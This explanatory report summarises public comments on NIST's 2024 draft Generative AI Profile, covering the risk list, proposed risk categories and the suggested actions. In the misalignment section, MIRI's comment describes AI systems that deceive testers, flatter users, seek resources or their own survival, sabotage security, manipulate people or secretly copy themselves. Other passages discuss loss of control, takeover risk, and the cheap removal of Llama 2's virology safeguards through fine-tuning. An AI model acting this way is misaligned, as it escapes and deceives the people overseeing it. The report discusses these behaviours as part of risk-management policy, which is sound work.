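# Public Comments on NIST's 2024 Draft Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)

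## What was the draft profile, and who commented on it?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tools and technical standards. On April 29, 2024, it published a draft guide to managing the risks of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, and asked the public for comments by June 2. About eighty companies, associations, research groups and individuals submitted comments. The final version came out on July 26, 2024 as NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile.

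The profile extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. The AI RMF divides risk work into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and oversight inside the organisation. Map covers identifying what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding which risks to act on and then acting on them. Each function has numbered subcategories. For instance, Govern 1.1 covers knowing and documenting the legal requirements that apply.

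The AI RMF has no comprehensive list of AI risks, as SIIA (2024), the trade association of the software and information industry, pointed out in its comment. It is organised around the qualities a trustworthy system should have, such as being safe, secure, fair and transparent. (NIST is now revising it. According to NIST, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes an instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.)

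A profile adapts this general guide to something more specific. *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, a briefing from the law firm Hunton, describes profiles as companion documents on putting the AI RMF into practice, either in one sector or across sectors. The Generative AI Profile is cross-sector, meant to be equally usable by a bank or a hospital.

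NIST wrote the draft profile to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023 and President Trump has since revoked. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) of the order directed NIST to develop a companion resource to the AI RMF for generative AI. The summary chart in Brownstein's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists a deadline of 270 days. That deadline fell on July 26, 2024, the day NIST published the final version.

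The assignment bound only NIST. Companies can follow all, part or none of the profile, but they still had reasons to care about its wording. In *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*, a briefing from the comment period, the law firm Sheppard Mullin mentioned proposed state legislation that would give AI developers and deployers (those who build models and those who put them to use) a legal defence if they had complied with a recognised risk framework. The AI RMF is among the most cited of these frameworks. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, wrote in its briefing *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* that voluntary guidance can also shape an industry's expectations and contracts.

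### How NIST made the draft

Work began before the executive order, in June 2023, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a public working group on generative AI. Its members were volunteer experts from the public and private sectors, and its first job was to gather input on guidance of this kind. The group had more than 2,500 members by the time of the draft, according to the department's press release *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*.

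The group settled on four priorities, which NIST sets out in the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024): governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. Content provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how someone altered it, carried for example by a watermark. Incident disclosure lets others learn when a system has failed or caused harm. Provenance had a particularly strong influence on the draft and appears in many of its actions.

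The other main input was a request for information that NIST (2023) published on December 21, 2023. It covered much more than the profile. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Seeks Public Comment on Developing Standards and Guidelines* (2024) lists six topics, including auditing AI, reducing risks from synthetic content, and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Responses were due on February 2, 2024. NIST planned to combine them with the working group's output in a draft, according to its *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*.

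Those February responses are easy to confuse with the comments on the draft because some organisations submitted both. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) mention in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* that they had also answered the earlier request. They work with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. Only their later submission is about the draft, which was not yet public in February.

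Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the journalist Gabby Miller that NIST was "notoriously underfunded, understaffed" and called its work under a six-month deadline "really quite heroic" (Miller, 2024, *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*).

### The twelve risks

According to AgencyIQ's *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST’s new AI guidance*, the draft was 80 pages long and consisted mostly of tables of actions. The description here is based on long quotations from the draft in the comments and in reports from those weeks.

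NIST wrote the draft mostly with large general-purpose models in mind. In a note on the first page, it said it would generally use "generative AI" to mean what the executive order called dual-use foundation models. Murray and colleagues quote a definition of these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and apply across a wide range of contexts. NIST also acknowledged that not all generative AI is based on foundation models, which left the scope slightly unclear.

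Then came the risk list, covering risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Sheppard Mullin reproduced the definitions at length. In shortened form they are:

1. **CBRN Information:** easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Confabulation:** false content that a model states with confidence, often called hallucination.
3. **Dangerous or Violent Recommendations:** threats, incitement and radicalising content, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm.
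4. **Data Privacy:** leaks of health, location, biometric or other sensitive data, and the unmasking of anonymous people.
5. **Environmental:** the heavy use of resources in training models, and the damage to ecosystems that may follow.
6. **Human-AI Configuration:** trouble in how people and AI systems work together, from over-reliance and emotional entanglement to misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by the system.
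7. **Information Integrity:** cheap production of unvetted content, up to large disinformation campaigns.
8. **Information Security:** help with hacking, malware and phishing, along with new openings for attacks on AI systems themselves.
9. **Intellectual Property:** unauthorised use of copyrighted or trademarked material, exposure of trade secrets, plagiarism.
10. **Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content:** including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without their consent.
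11. **Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization:** hate speech and stereotypes, worse performance for some groups and languages, and a sameness in outputs that lowers their quality.
12. **Value Chain and Component Integration:** third-party parts, including data, that nobody can trace or that nobody vetted properly.

The draft lists its twelve risks alphabetically, so their numbers are not a ranking. The risks also vary widely in breadth. Confabulation is one kind of failure, while Human-AI Configuration covers a person's unwarranted distrust of an algorithm, a user's attachment to a chatbot, and misalignment, in which a system acts on objectives its developers or users did not intend. The word "misalignment" does not appear in the other eleven definitions.

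Sources differ on how many risks the draft listed. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced 13. Miller counted 10, apparently because two pairs of neighbouring entries had run together in the list. Commenters who worked through the draft, including SIIA, counted 12. According to Miller, NIST also cautioned in the draft that many risks of generative AI are unknown, and that the known ones are hard to estimate while outsiders cannot see the training data and the science of measuring AI is immature.

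### How an action table worked

The rest of the draft listed more than 400 suggested actions in tables, grouped by AI RMF subcategory. In the action number MP-4.1-012, for example, MP stands for Map (the other prefixes are GV, MS and MG). The 4.1 refers to the subcategory on the technical and legal risks of a system's components, including third-party data and software, and 012 means the action is the twelfth listed there.

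This single numbered action, which SIIA quotes in full, could cover a fair part of an engineering department's routine work. It begins with "Implement reproducibility techniques", meaning methods that let someone else repeat the work and get the same result. It then calls on organisations to share data "publicly or privately", develop code to standard practices, document experiments, use version control, keep records of each model version and its parameters, and set up a process for testing and validation.

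Each row also linked its action to entries on the risk list. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, reproduced draft rows in its blog post *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles*. Under Govern 1.1, for example, telling end users that they are dealing with generative AI is linked to Human-AI Configuration, and aligning the use of generative AI with data and copyright laws is linked to Data Privacy and Intellectual Property.

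NIST listed the relevant "AI actors" at the foot of each table. It defined them by the task they perform, such as "Governance and Oversight". SIIA notes that this label can fit organisations that design a system as well as those that only deploy one. NIST did include a general caution that not every action would apply to every actor.

Some tables were tagged "foundational", and NIST explained that organisations should treat these as "the minimum set of actions to be taken". The tag applied to whole subcategories, as Murray and colleagues observed, so every action listed under a tagged subcategory counted as foundational, including MP-4.1-012. Govern 1.1 had the tag, but Manage 4.2, on continual improvement, did not. SIIA counted more than 315 foundational actions.

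### The consultation

NIST released the profile with three other drafts, covering secure software development for generative AI (SP 800-218A), technical methods for labelling and detecting synthetic content (AI 100-4), and a plan for international work on AI standards (AI 100-5). It asked for comments on the profile's glossary, risk list and actions.

NIST (2024) published the formal notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on May 7, eight days after the drafts came out. That left 26 days until the deadline of 11:59 p.m. on June 2, and NIST warned that late comments "may not be considered". People could comment by email, by post or through the government's regulations website. NIST promised to publish all relevant comments that arrived on time and refused to take any in confidence, so a company could support its argument with unpublished test results only by making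 them public.

On NIST's list of submissions about the profile, 62 of the 82 entries are dated June 2, the Sunday when comments closed. NIST also posted four later entries. Those from Leela AI, the Society of Actuaries and SIIA are dated June 3 (although SIIA's letter is dated June 2), and the one from USTelecom, a broadband trade association, is dated June 26. NIST had 54 days between the close of comments and the order's deadline to read the submissions and revise the text.

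### Who commented

The 82 entries come from 81 submitters, since one individual, Hugo Wong, submitted two. Submitters are grouped below by their main type, though a few could fit in another group. Conjecture, for instance, is a company, but it is listed with the AI safety organisations because that is its field.

| Kind of submitter | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 27 | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Hugging Face, Lockheed Martin, Kaiser Permanente |
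| Trade and industry associations | 12 | BSA, TechNet, American Bankers Association |
| Individuals | 12 | One of them anonymous |
| AI safety and AI governance organisations | 9 | METR, Apollo Research, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Civil society groups | 7 | Electronic Privacy Information Center, Public Knowledge, Queer in AI |
| Universities and colleges | 6 | Stanford, Johns Hopkins, Syracuse |
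| Professional, standards and research bodies | 4 | Society of Actuaries, UL Research Institutes |
| Government bodies | 2 | Tennessee's attorney general with 13 states; Invest India |
| Unclear from the name | 2 | Security Practice Group |

Business accounts for 39 of the 81, and its share is larger if the associations are weighted by membership, since SIIA alone represents nearly 400 companies. But few of the 27 companies train their own large models. Many are defence contractors, consultancies and security firms that would encounter the profile as users of AI built by others.

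Some entries on the list represent a broader group than their names suggest, and others a narrower one. The entry headed by Tennessee represents a group of states, and three music industry associations share another. Murray and colleagues are listed as the Centre for the Governance of AI, but they state in their submission that the views are their own and not the centre's. The "Stanford" entry may also be the work of a few researchers.

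Google and Anthropic, both leading developers of generative AI in 2024, are missing from the list. That is weak evidence that they did not comment, because the list may be incomplete. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, says it commented on the draft but is also missing. A comment could also have been listed elsewhere, because NIST kept a separate list for SP 800-218A and some organisations, like SIIA, addressed more than one of the four drafts in a single letter.

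## What did commenters want changed in the list of risks?

NIST asked for advice on how to sort the twelve risks. Commenters gave it, but they also argued about whether generative AI needed its own list, what was missing from the list, and whether the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covered the right things.

Searches by name did not find the text of any June submission from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, METR, Apollo Research, the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Policy. The views of Amazon and FAR AI are also missing. The industry comments covered here therefore come from SIIA, the software trade association, and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets, and they can't be taken as the views of the largest developers.

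### Does generative AI need its own list?

SIIA (2024) thought the list looked like a new method for one class of AI, even though the AI RMF already organised risk by the characteristics of a trustworthy system. SIIA placed eleven of the twelve risks under those characteristics.

| Trustworthy AI characteristic | Risks that SIIA placed there |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Information Integrity; Confabulation |
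| Safe | CBRN Information; Dangerous or Violent Recommendations; Information Security; Obscene Content |
| Secure and resilient | Information Security; Intellectual Property; Value Chain |
| Explainable and interpretable | Human-AI Configuration; Information Integrity; Confabulation |
| Privacy-enhanced | Data Privacy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Human-AI Configuration; Obscene Content; Toxicity and Bias |
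| Accountable and transparent | Intellectual Property; Dangerous or Violent Recommendations; Obscene Content; Toxicity and Bias; Value Chain |

Only "Environmental" had no place, and SIIA advised NIST to deal with it separately.

SIIA gave three practical reasons. The characteristics already give people a common vocabulary for all kinds of AI. They would also stay current longer than a list of risks, which NIST would have to keep revising as research advanced and courts ruled on copyright. And other governments were starting to align their guidance with the AI RMF. NIST had matched its terms with those in Japan's AI guidelines for business, for example, and a separate scheme for generative AI could complicate that work.

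Nine of the eleven risks that SIIA mapped fall under more than one characteristic. Obscene content falls under three, so a company worried about fake intimate images would have to look in three places. A bigger problem is that SIIA put Human-AI Configuration, which includes misaligned goals and deceptive systems, under explainability and fairness but not under safety.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy and research group in Washington, also wanted NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of general AI risks. In a summary of its June comments, EPIC (2024) said that many of the remedies, such as collecting less data, assessing a system's impact, and red-teaming, work across different kinds of AI.

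EPIC gave a further reason in September 2024, in comments on a different NIST draft about the misuse of powerful models. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) argued that attackers can exploit a model's biases to reconstruct parts of its training data, so guidance that ignores bias will be worse at preventing misuse. This argument applies less to the Generative AI Profile, which did list bias and privacy.

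SIIA wanted NIST to fold the list into the AI RMF's characteristics, but EPIC did not object to using a list. EPIC recommended its own typology of AI harms as a model, commented on NIST's twelve entries and proposed a thirteenth.

### How should NIST sort the risks?

Murray and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI accepted the idea of a list and tried to make it easier to use. They thought a grouping of risks should above all help people reduce them. Because different organisations can act at different points, they offered three groupings and suggested that NIST publish more than one.

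One proposal groups the risks by stage of a model's life. It places environmental damage, intellectual property, data privacy and the value chain under design, training and testing. CBRN information, information security, confabulation, dangerous recommendations and obscene content come under deployment and use. Human-AI Configuration, information integrity and bias come under the longer period in which a model spreads through society.

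Another sorts the risks by the three main inputs to training: data, algorithms and computing power. For instance, it puts data privacy and intellectual property under data, confabulation under algorithms, and environmental damage under computing power. A company that supplies computing power could then find the risk most relevant to it.

The last grouping asks who contributes to the harm:

- **Malicious users:** CBRN information, intellectual property, information integrity, information security and obscene content.
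- **Well-meaning users:** Human-AI Configuration, bias, confabulation, dangerous recommendations and data privacy.
- **The wider AI industry:** environmental damage and the value chain.

This grouping is probably the most intuitive of the three, but it has no category for harms that the model itself causes. If a system deceived its developers, that would fall under Human-AI Configuration, which this grouping places among the harms that well-meaning users contribute to.

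Murray and colleagues also objected that "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" overlapped with "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations," because both included harmful output. They suggested limiting the first entry to inequality and discrimination. Companies often make one person responsible for each risk, which is difficult when entries overlap. Murray and colleagues also thought "Human-AI Configuration" combined problems too different for a single remedy.

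Some commenters thought that certain entries were not really risks. They said Information Security mixed a danger that models create, such as help with hacking, with a missing safeguard, such as poor protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make the model work). They called Value Chain and Component Integration a "risk driver" because badly sourced data does no harm by itself but makes other risks worse, much as a race between companies does. Hugging Face, by contrast, agreed with NIST that unvetted third-party components belonged on the list, and asked for guidance on judging how reliable they are.

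The distinction matters if the list is for assigning responsibility, but less if it is a set of reminders, because a company that buys its model needs to think about suppliers whether or not "supplier" is strictly a risk. The draft did not specify which purpose the list served. Murray and colleagues asked NIST to state the list's scope, including which harms count, how severe they must be, how far ahead to look, and whether the list covers risks to society or only to the companies that build and deploy AI.

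In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, an advocacy group's submission, Garcia (2024) argued that Intellectual Property differs from most of the other entries because it is almost entirely about money, while they threaten people's safety, their rights or society as a whole. Existing law also lets companies estimate what an infringement would cost them, so they have strong reason to deal with the risk unprompted. Garcia worried that they would be too cautious, and wanted the entry to warn that a company that throws out useful training data for fear of a lawsuit may end up with a more biased model. Garcia acknowledged that creators may also care about control over their work, but thought US intellectual property law was a poor tool for protecting that.

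### What was missing from the list?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, made the most detailed proposal for a new entry. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), MIRI asked NIST to make misalignment a separate category instead of including it under Human-AI Configuration.

MIRI argued that misalignment needs different measurements and remedies from over-reliance and emotional attachment. Over-reliance and attachment arise between a person and a system, even a simple chatbot. A misaligned system acts as if it had goals its developers didn't intend, and it can do harm without any user being involved. One of the draft's actions for Human-AI Configuration is to tell people that they are dealing with generative AI. This could help someone who trusts a chatbot too much, but it would do nothing about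 a model that deceives its testers.

Misalignment can begin when training rewards something that only approximates what developers want. The approximation can work well in training and then fail in use. MIRI's example from existing models was sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they are likely to want to hear. More capable systems might also seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources or their own survival. MIRI thought this could lead them to sabotage security systems, manipulate people or secretly copy themselves elsewhere. It conceded that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the necessary abilities, but said the risk would grow as systems improved.

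It proposed actions under all four functions of the AI RMF:

- **Govern:** before continuing to develop or deploy a system capable of large-scale harm, make an affirmative case that doing so is safe.
- **Map:** check whether the system has abilities nobody intended, and test regularly whether its operators understand what it is doing, including the combined effect of many small steps.
- **Measure:** test whether the system can evade or manipulate evaluations, run red-teaming exercises as if it were working against its own safeguards, and never assume that a risk is small because it is hard to measure.
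- **Manage:** monitor the system constantly, and make sure that staff can switch it off even when there is a strong financial reason not to.

For the action under Govern, MIRI wanted the safety case to "guarantee" that the system would not cause harm, but it also wrote that developers have very little understanding of how most AI systems work. If they understand that little, no developer could give the guarantee, and the action would amount to a halt for any system capable of large-scale harm.

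MIRI's definition of misalignment is also too loose, because it covers any case in which a system's objectives, actions or behaviour fail to match human "values, intentions, or expectations". A chatbot that invents a court case fails to match expectations, so confabulation would count as misalignment. Elsewhere, the submission more narrowly describes systems that act as if they had goals of their own, which would have made a better entry. There is still a strong case for separating misalignment from the Human-AI Configuration entry, and Murray and colleagues' complaint about that entry supports it.

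Murray and colleagues suggested six additions:

- **Labour automation:** job losses, and the harm to health and social life that tends to accompany them.
- **Persuasion and deception:** systems that manipulate people or mislead them.
- **Accidents:** damage from unreliable or badly designed systems, as opposed to deliberate misuse.
- **Collective failure:** harm that appears only when many organisations use the same model. If a model is biased against a group and most employers use it for hiring, members of that group may be turned down everywhere.
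- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct advanced systems, which may pursue goals of their own.
- **Election interference:** synthetic content made to influence votes.

Of the six proposed additions, labour automation and collective failure were the most clearly new. The draft's Information Integrity entry already covered large disinformation campaigns, and Murray and colleagues' description of persuasion and deception includes election tampering and loss of control, so adding all six would have worsened the overlap they complained about. Their loss-of-control entry also shares much of its content with MIRI's misalignment category. But misalignment is a cause of loss of control, so under Murray and colleagues' distinction between risks and risk drivers, it might be a driver.

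The Center for AI Policy made a related criticism in *What's Missing From NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI?* (2024), an article published on May 13, over two weeks before the group sent NIST its comments. The Center called for an entry on "takeover risk", the chance that AI systems permanently escape human control. It also asked NIST to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. It argued that writing a plan is not fundamentally different from writing an essay, so language models would soon be able to act on plans as well. The Center was right that agents were coming, and they are now in wide use. But this does not show that a takeover is likely, and the article offered little evidence on how one would happen.

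EPIC wanted the list to include data degradation, the damage to training data as AI-generated material spreads. Hugging Face described the same process under Confabulation, saying that false statements from models end up on the internet and later models learn from them. It also noted that the draft mentioned model collapse, a loss of quality and variety in models trained on synthetic data, in connection with homogenisation. EPIC's proposal would therefore have listed separately a problem that NIST had already partly recognised.

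Hugging Face otherwise worked within the twelve categories. Its main complaint about coverage was that the environmental entry concentrated on the energy needed to train models. It wanted NIST to include the energy used to adapt and run them, as well as the water and other resources that data centres and chip factories consume. It added that nobody could say how much each stage contributes without standard measurements, which NIST was well placed to set.

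### Was "CBRN Information" the right category?

The draft described its first risk as easier access to dangerous information about CBRN weapons or "other dangerous biological materials". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological weapons, thought this description was both too broad and too narrow.

The wording was too broad because much information related to such weapons is harmless. It would cover general facts about the anthrax bacterium, a pathogen that also occurs naturally. "Dangerous biological materials" could mean both a virus capable of starting a pandemic and a laboratory chemical that gives one person a severe allergic reaction.

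The center thought the draft focused too narrowly on information, because an attacker needs more than that. An AI tutor might coach a novice through the practical difficulties of laboratory work, and AI-controlled robots might one day make a pathogen from scratch. The draft did discuss biological design tools, specialised models that can generate new biological structures, but the center thought it treated them too much as sources of information.

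The center proposed renaming the category to "CBRN Capabilities" so that it would cover any AI capability that could enable society-wide harm. It also suggested listing the four hazards separately, because biological design tools are advancing much faster than nuclear or radiological ones and call for different safeguards. However, its staff claimed expertise only in biological risks, so its argument supports a separate entry for biology better than it supports four entries. Among biological risks, the center wanted organisations to start with models that could help someone revive extinct viruses or create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

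Hugging Face was less worried about CBRN attacks, which it considered unlikely with the technology of the time because attackers would still need materials and laboratory skill. It cited studies by OpenAI and the research institute RAND. The Johns Hopkins center cited the same OpenAI study as a warning, because experts with access to GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of planning a biological attack, though the differences were not statistically significant. The center also argued that laboratory skill was becoming less of an obstacle, since researchers can rent automated equipment and operate it remotely.

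A result that is not statistically significant is weak support for either side, because it leaves open whether GPT-4 helped. The center added that none of the small studies until then had tested models trained specifically on material such as virology papers, or language models combined with biological design tools. The studies tested the models of early 2024 and cannot show what the much stronger models of 2026 can do.

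The center also criticized the suggested actions. It named four on CBRN information, all of which dealt with training data: keeping the information out, removing it, measuring how much is there, or reviewing the data for it. Hugging Face praised one of the four, MG-3.1-007, for also scanning model outputs. But as Garcia quotes it, that action includes output scans only for plagiarism and protected material such as trade secrets.

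The draft was not quite as one-sided as the center implied, because it also included a check on the finished system. Murray and colleagues quote another action, MS-2.6-010, under which organisations would verify that a system properly handles queries that could lead to malicious uses, including "weapons creation".

Still, the center had a good example of why cleaning the data is not enough, since outsiders can easily add what a developer left out. The developers of Evo, a biological design model, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes humans, animals and plants) out of its training data and released the model's weights to the public. Less than a month later, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a type of virus that infects humans, though those shells are a long way from a pandemic weapon.

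Safeguards added after the initial training can fail in the same way. The center cited researchers at MIT who spent $200 on computing to remove the virology safeguards from Llama 2, a language model with public weights. It therefore wanted actions for every stage, from before training to after deployment. It also wanted an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a developer releases any weights, because adding protections afterwards is difficult or impossible.

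## What did commenters say about the suggested actions?

The software trade association SIIA thought NIST had marked far too many of the 400-odd suggested actions as essential. Murray and colleagues at GovAI thought so too, although they and SIIA wanted quite different things from the risk list.

### Which actions come first?

NIST gave conflicting advice in its introduction to the tables. It told organisations to prioritise actions according to their situation and how they used generative AI, but it also presented the actions tagged "foundational" as a minimum. SIIA agreed that priorities should depend on context and thought the tag ran counter to this. Over 315 actions had the tag, so an organisation that treated them all as a minimum would have had little left to prioritise.

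SIIA wanted the recommended actions to depend on the system. It suggested that NIST begin the profile by describing kinds of generative AI by features such as architecture, training method, uses, computing needs and openness, and then match actions to each kind. Some developers keep a model entirely closed, some offer it through a hosted service, and others publish the weights, so the same safeguards won't suit all of them. SIIA also thought several actions were meant for tools the general public uses and fitted poorly with tools a business has built for one specific task.

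Murray and colleagues wanted NIST to label each action as core or non-core, instead of tagging whole subcategories. They also wanted the actions sorted by how mature an organisation must be to carry them out and how mature the necessary technology is. For example, a company can set up a feedback form or a hotline for users straight away (MG-4.1-004), but it might have to wait for better tools to track AI-generated content with watermarks or blockchain records (MG-4.1-008).

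Under SIIA's approach, a firm that uses a text generator only to draft internal memos could leave out many actions because its system poses little risk. With a core list, the firm would presumably do the core actions and add others as its risk management matured. SIIA's approach fits each case better, but NIST would have had to work out which features make a system risky. A core list is easier to use and check. However, someone has to choose what goes in it, and neither submission contains such a list.

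SIIA attached a list of 52 numbered actions and two whole subcategories that it wanted NIST to refine. It gave five general reasons, including technical feasibility, unsettled law and the burden on organisations, but did not say which reason applied to which action. Hugging Face praised at least five of the 52 actions. One of the two subcategories, Manage 2.4, includes provisions for switching a system off, which MIRI wanted NIST to strengthen.

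Sorting by maturity also has a drawback. Murray and colleagues observed that many developers had no internal audit function and had not decided how much risk they would tolerate. If NIST had reserved these steps for mature organisations, a young company with a powerful model could have put them off. That would have been odd, because Murray and colleagues wanted developers to have an audit function that reports directly to the board, a board risk committee that meets at least quarterly, and a senior executive for risk who has no responsibility for products.

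They listed 22 practices. They thought the draft covered a few well, such as red-teaming, but found no mention of others, such as keeping a register of identified risks. So their version of the profile would have had a clearer order but probably more actions.

They particularly wanted NIST to give more prominence to two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer pauses work on a model or holds back its release. A risk threshold separates risks into acceptable, unacceptable, and acceptable only under certain conditions. The draft covered both in a single action, GV-4.3-003, on "go/no-go" decisions before deployment. Capability thresholds are easier to apply because a developer can test what a model can do. To apply a risk threshold, the developer also has to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and Murray and colleagues wanted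 at least semi-quantitative estimates of both.

They also asked for an overall safety policy on catastrophic risks, including a commitment to pause when safety measures are inadequate for a model's abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, and 13 other companies had recently promised to write them. The request was therefore fairly modest for large developers, but it made little sense for the firm with the memos.

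Other commenters cared more about finding the right action than about cutting the list. An industry association that fights spam, malware and other online abuse objected in *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group* that many actions had no link to any of the twelve risks. It also mentioned overlap with other NIST guidance. Murray and colleagues found an action that NIST had linked to "Unknowns", which wasn't on the risk list.

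Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, wanted users to be able to filter the actions by the characteristics of their model. *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile* (Gamboa, 2024) also suggested breaking actions into achievable steps and defining what evidence each one requires. Credo AI had a commercial interest, as it was building the profile into its own product. But its point about evidence was good, because without defined evidence requirements, two organisations could both report completing an action after doing very different things.

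### Who should carry them out?

SIIA blamed part of the confusion on NIST's definition of "AI actors" by task rather than by position in the supply chain. For example, it said, a company that designs a system can't make disclosures to end users or monitor later use if another company runs the product. A company that deploys someone else's model can't document the data sources, because it did not choose them. SIIA called such actions "infeasible" for these companies and asked NIST to specify who should do what.

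"Infeasible" is a slight overstatement. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, and loses that ability only when it lets others run the model themselves. A deployer can ask for documentation of the data before it signs a contract. NIST would therefore have had to consider how much access each company has, as well as whether it is a developer or a deployer. SIIA came close to making this point when it noted that a company using a custom model internally faces different risks from one that offers a model to the public.

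BSA (2024), another software trade association, also asked NIST to match its recommendations to an organisation's role. M3AAWG noted that NIST had warned readers not every action applied to everyone, but had given them little help in working out which ones applied to them. M3AAWG also wanted guidance on managing AI vendors, since most organisations would use models from other companies.

M3AAWG raised a problem about open-source models. Several actions implied that the original developer was responsible for what other people produced with its model. But someone who downloads a model can remove its guardrails, train it further for phishing, or hide malware in its weights. M3AAWG didn't propose an answer, but asked NIST to clarify how far the developer's responsibility extends and what controls the developer needs.

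ACT | The App Association, an association of small software developers, argued in *Comments of ACT* (2024) that those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have appropriate incentives to do so. By this standard, the developer of an open model would be responsible for testing it before release, but much less responsible for what others did to it afterwards. The association attached a framework that assigned roles in healthcare AI and matched them to the AI RMF's functions. It did not apply the principle to any of the draft's numbered actions, so NIST would have had to do that itself.

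### Should developers share their data?

These complaints could overlap in a single action, such as MP-4.1-012, a long, foundational action on reproducibility. SIIA objected that sharing data, one of the action's steps, would create a security risk and could expose valuable intellectual property.

Hugging Face supported the same action. It saw reproducibility as a way to deal with confabulation, and thought public benchmarks and leaderboards, which compare models on the same tests, could help achieve it. Outsiders can run a benchmark without seeing the training data. M3AAWG similarly wrote that external benchmarking might sometimes achieve as much as opening data for inspection. It was worried more about safety than trade secrets, because a dataset that includes regional slurs or terms for violent crimes, for example, could give people ideas for prompts that make a model misbehave.

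The action also allowed private sharing, which weakens SIIA's objection, although NIST did not specify who could receive the data. A developer might reasonably show data to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement but refuse to publish it. The action's other tasks, such as version control and keeping experiment records, were far less controversial. If NIST had split up the action, as Credo AI's general advice on achievable steps would suggest, organisations could have adopted the routine parts while the argument over data continued.

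### How much outside scrutiny?

Several actions recommended third-party audits. SIIA thought it was too early to call such audits foundational, because auditors had no standard tools or methods and their work could expose trade secrets or sensitive data. It asked NIST to narrow the actions and present audits as suggestions rather than "must have" steps. BSA also wanted revisions, but its published summary does not include its reasons.

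MIRI wanted developers to let impartial, qualified auditors assess how safe a system is and how securely it is developed. It argued that the results should be public wherever that was safe, because the public has a stake in any system that could affect society as a whole. Murray and colleagues also wanted outsiders to check a developer's risk policies and assessments. They pointed out that the draft's action GV-4.1-003 referred to external audits only as a form of "structured public feedback". They wanted whistleblower policies specifically for generative AI too, since employees may see problems that an auditor misses.

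SIIA was right about the lack of standards, but narrower audits were already possible. Hugging Face mentioned a security audit of safetensors, its file format for storing models, and outside investigations that found image generators sexualising Asian women. Each examined a fairly specific question. Judging whether an entire system is safe is much harder, especially if MIRI was right that even developers have little understanding of how their systems work. NIST could have addressed much of SIIA's objection by saying what each audit should examine.

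Commenters disagreed less about red-teaming. BSA asked NIST to tailor its recommendations to specific circumstances, and Murray and colleagues wanted teams with varied expertise and aims. Hugging Face warned against relying on red-teaming alone and wanted organisations to combine it with impact assessments, external audits and consultation with the people a system is most likely to harm.

BSA asked NIST to revise the "trigger" for impact assessments, meaning the circumstances that call for one. It probably did not object to the assessments themselves, because in its February 2024 response to an earlier NIST request for information, it had recommended that developers and deployers of high-risk systems carry them out according to their role. Hugging Face favoured continuous privacy assessments, which a vendor could do itself or open to community feedback.

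BSA also warned that keeping documentation for a long time can create privacy problems. Records of what users typed into a chatbot, for instance, may contain personal information. Hugging Face wanted a separate action on data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the data an organisation needs. But an auditor can't examine records that a company has deleted, so NIST would have had to decide which records were worth keeping despite the privacy risk.

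MIRI and Hugging Face both supported public reports when something goes wrong, though MIRI made an exception where publication would be unsafe. Hugging Face proposed that developers treat any departure from a model's stated purpose as a flaw and report it. It suggested a central system like the one for common software vulnerabilities, perhaps coordinated by NIST's AI Safety Institute. This would have let deployers learn about faults in models they had bought but could not inspect.

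### How careful should companies be about copyright?

BSA wanted NIST to support the use of copyrighted and personal data in training. It called for "full legal use of data to train AI systems" (Mitchell, 2024, *BSA Provides Comments on NIST Guidance Documents on AI*). The word "legal" left open the main question, which Hugging Face described as whether training on copyrighted works without permission is infringement or fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

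Garcia, who worried that companies would be too cautious about copyright, proposed changes to four actions.

| Action | What the draft recommended | Garcia's change |
|---|---|---|
| MP-4.1-017 | Use trusted data that is licensed or open source, and make sure of the legal right to use proprietary data | Use trusted sources and get an independent legal review of permissible uses |
| MS-1.1-018 | Track how many data items intellectual property rights cover | Delete the action, or assess sources for items that such rights *may* cover |
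| MS-2.8-001 | Compile statistics on infringement, among other things | Say "alleged" infringement |
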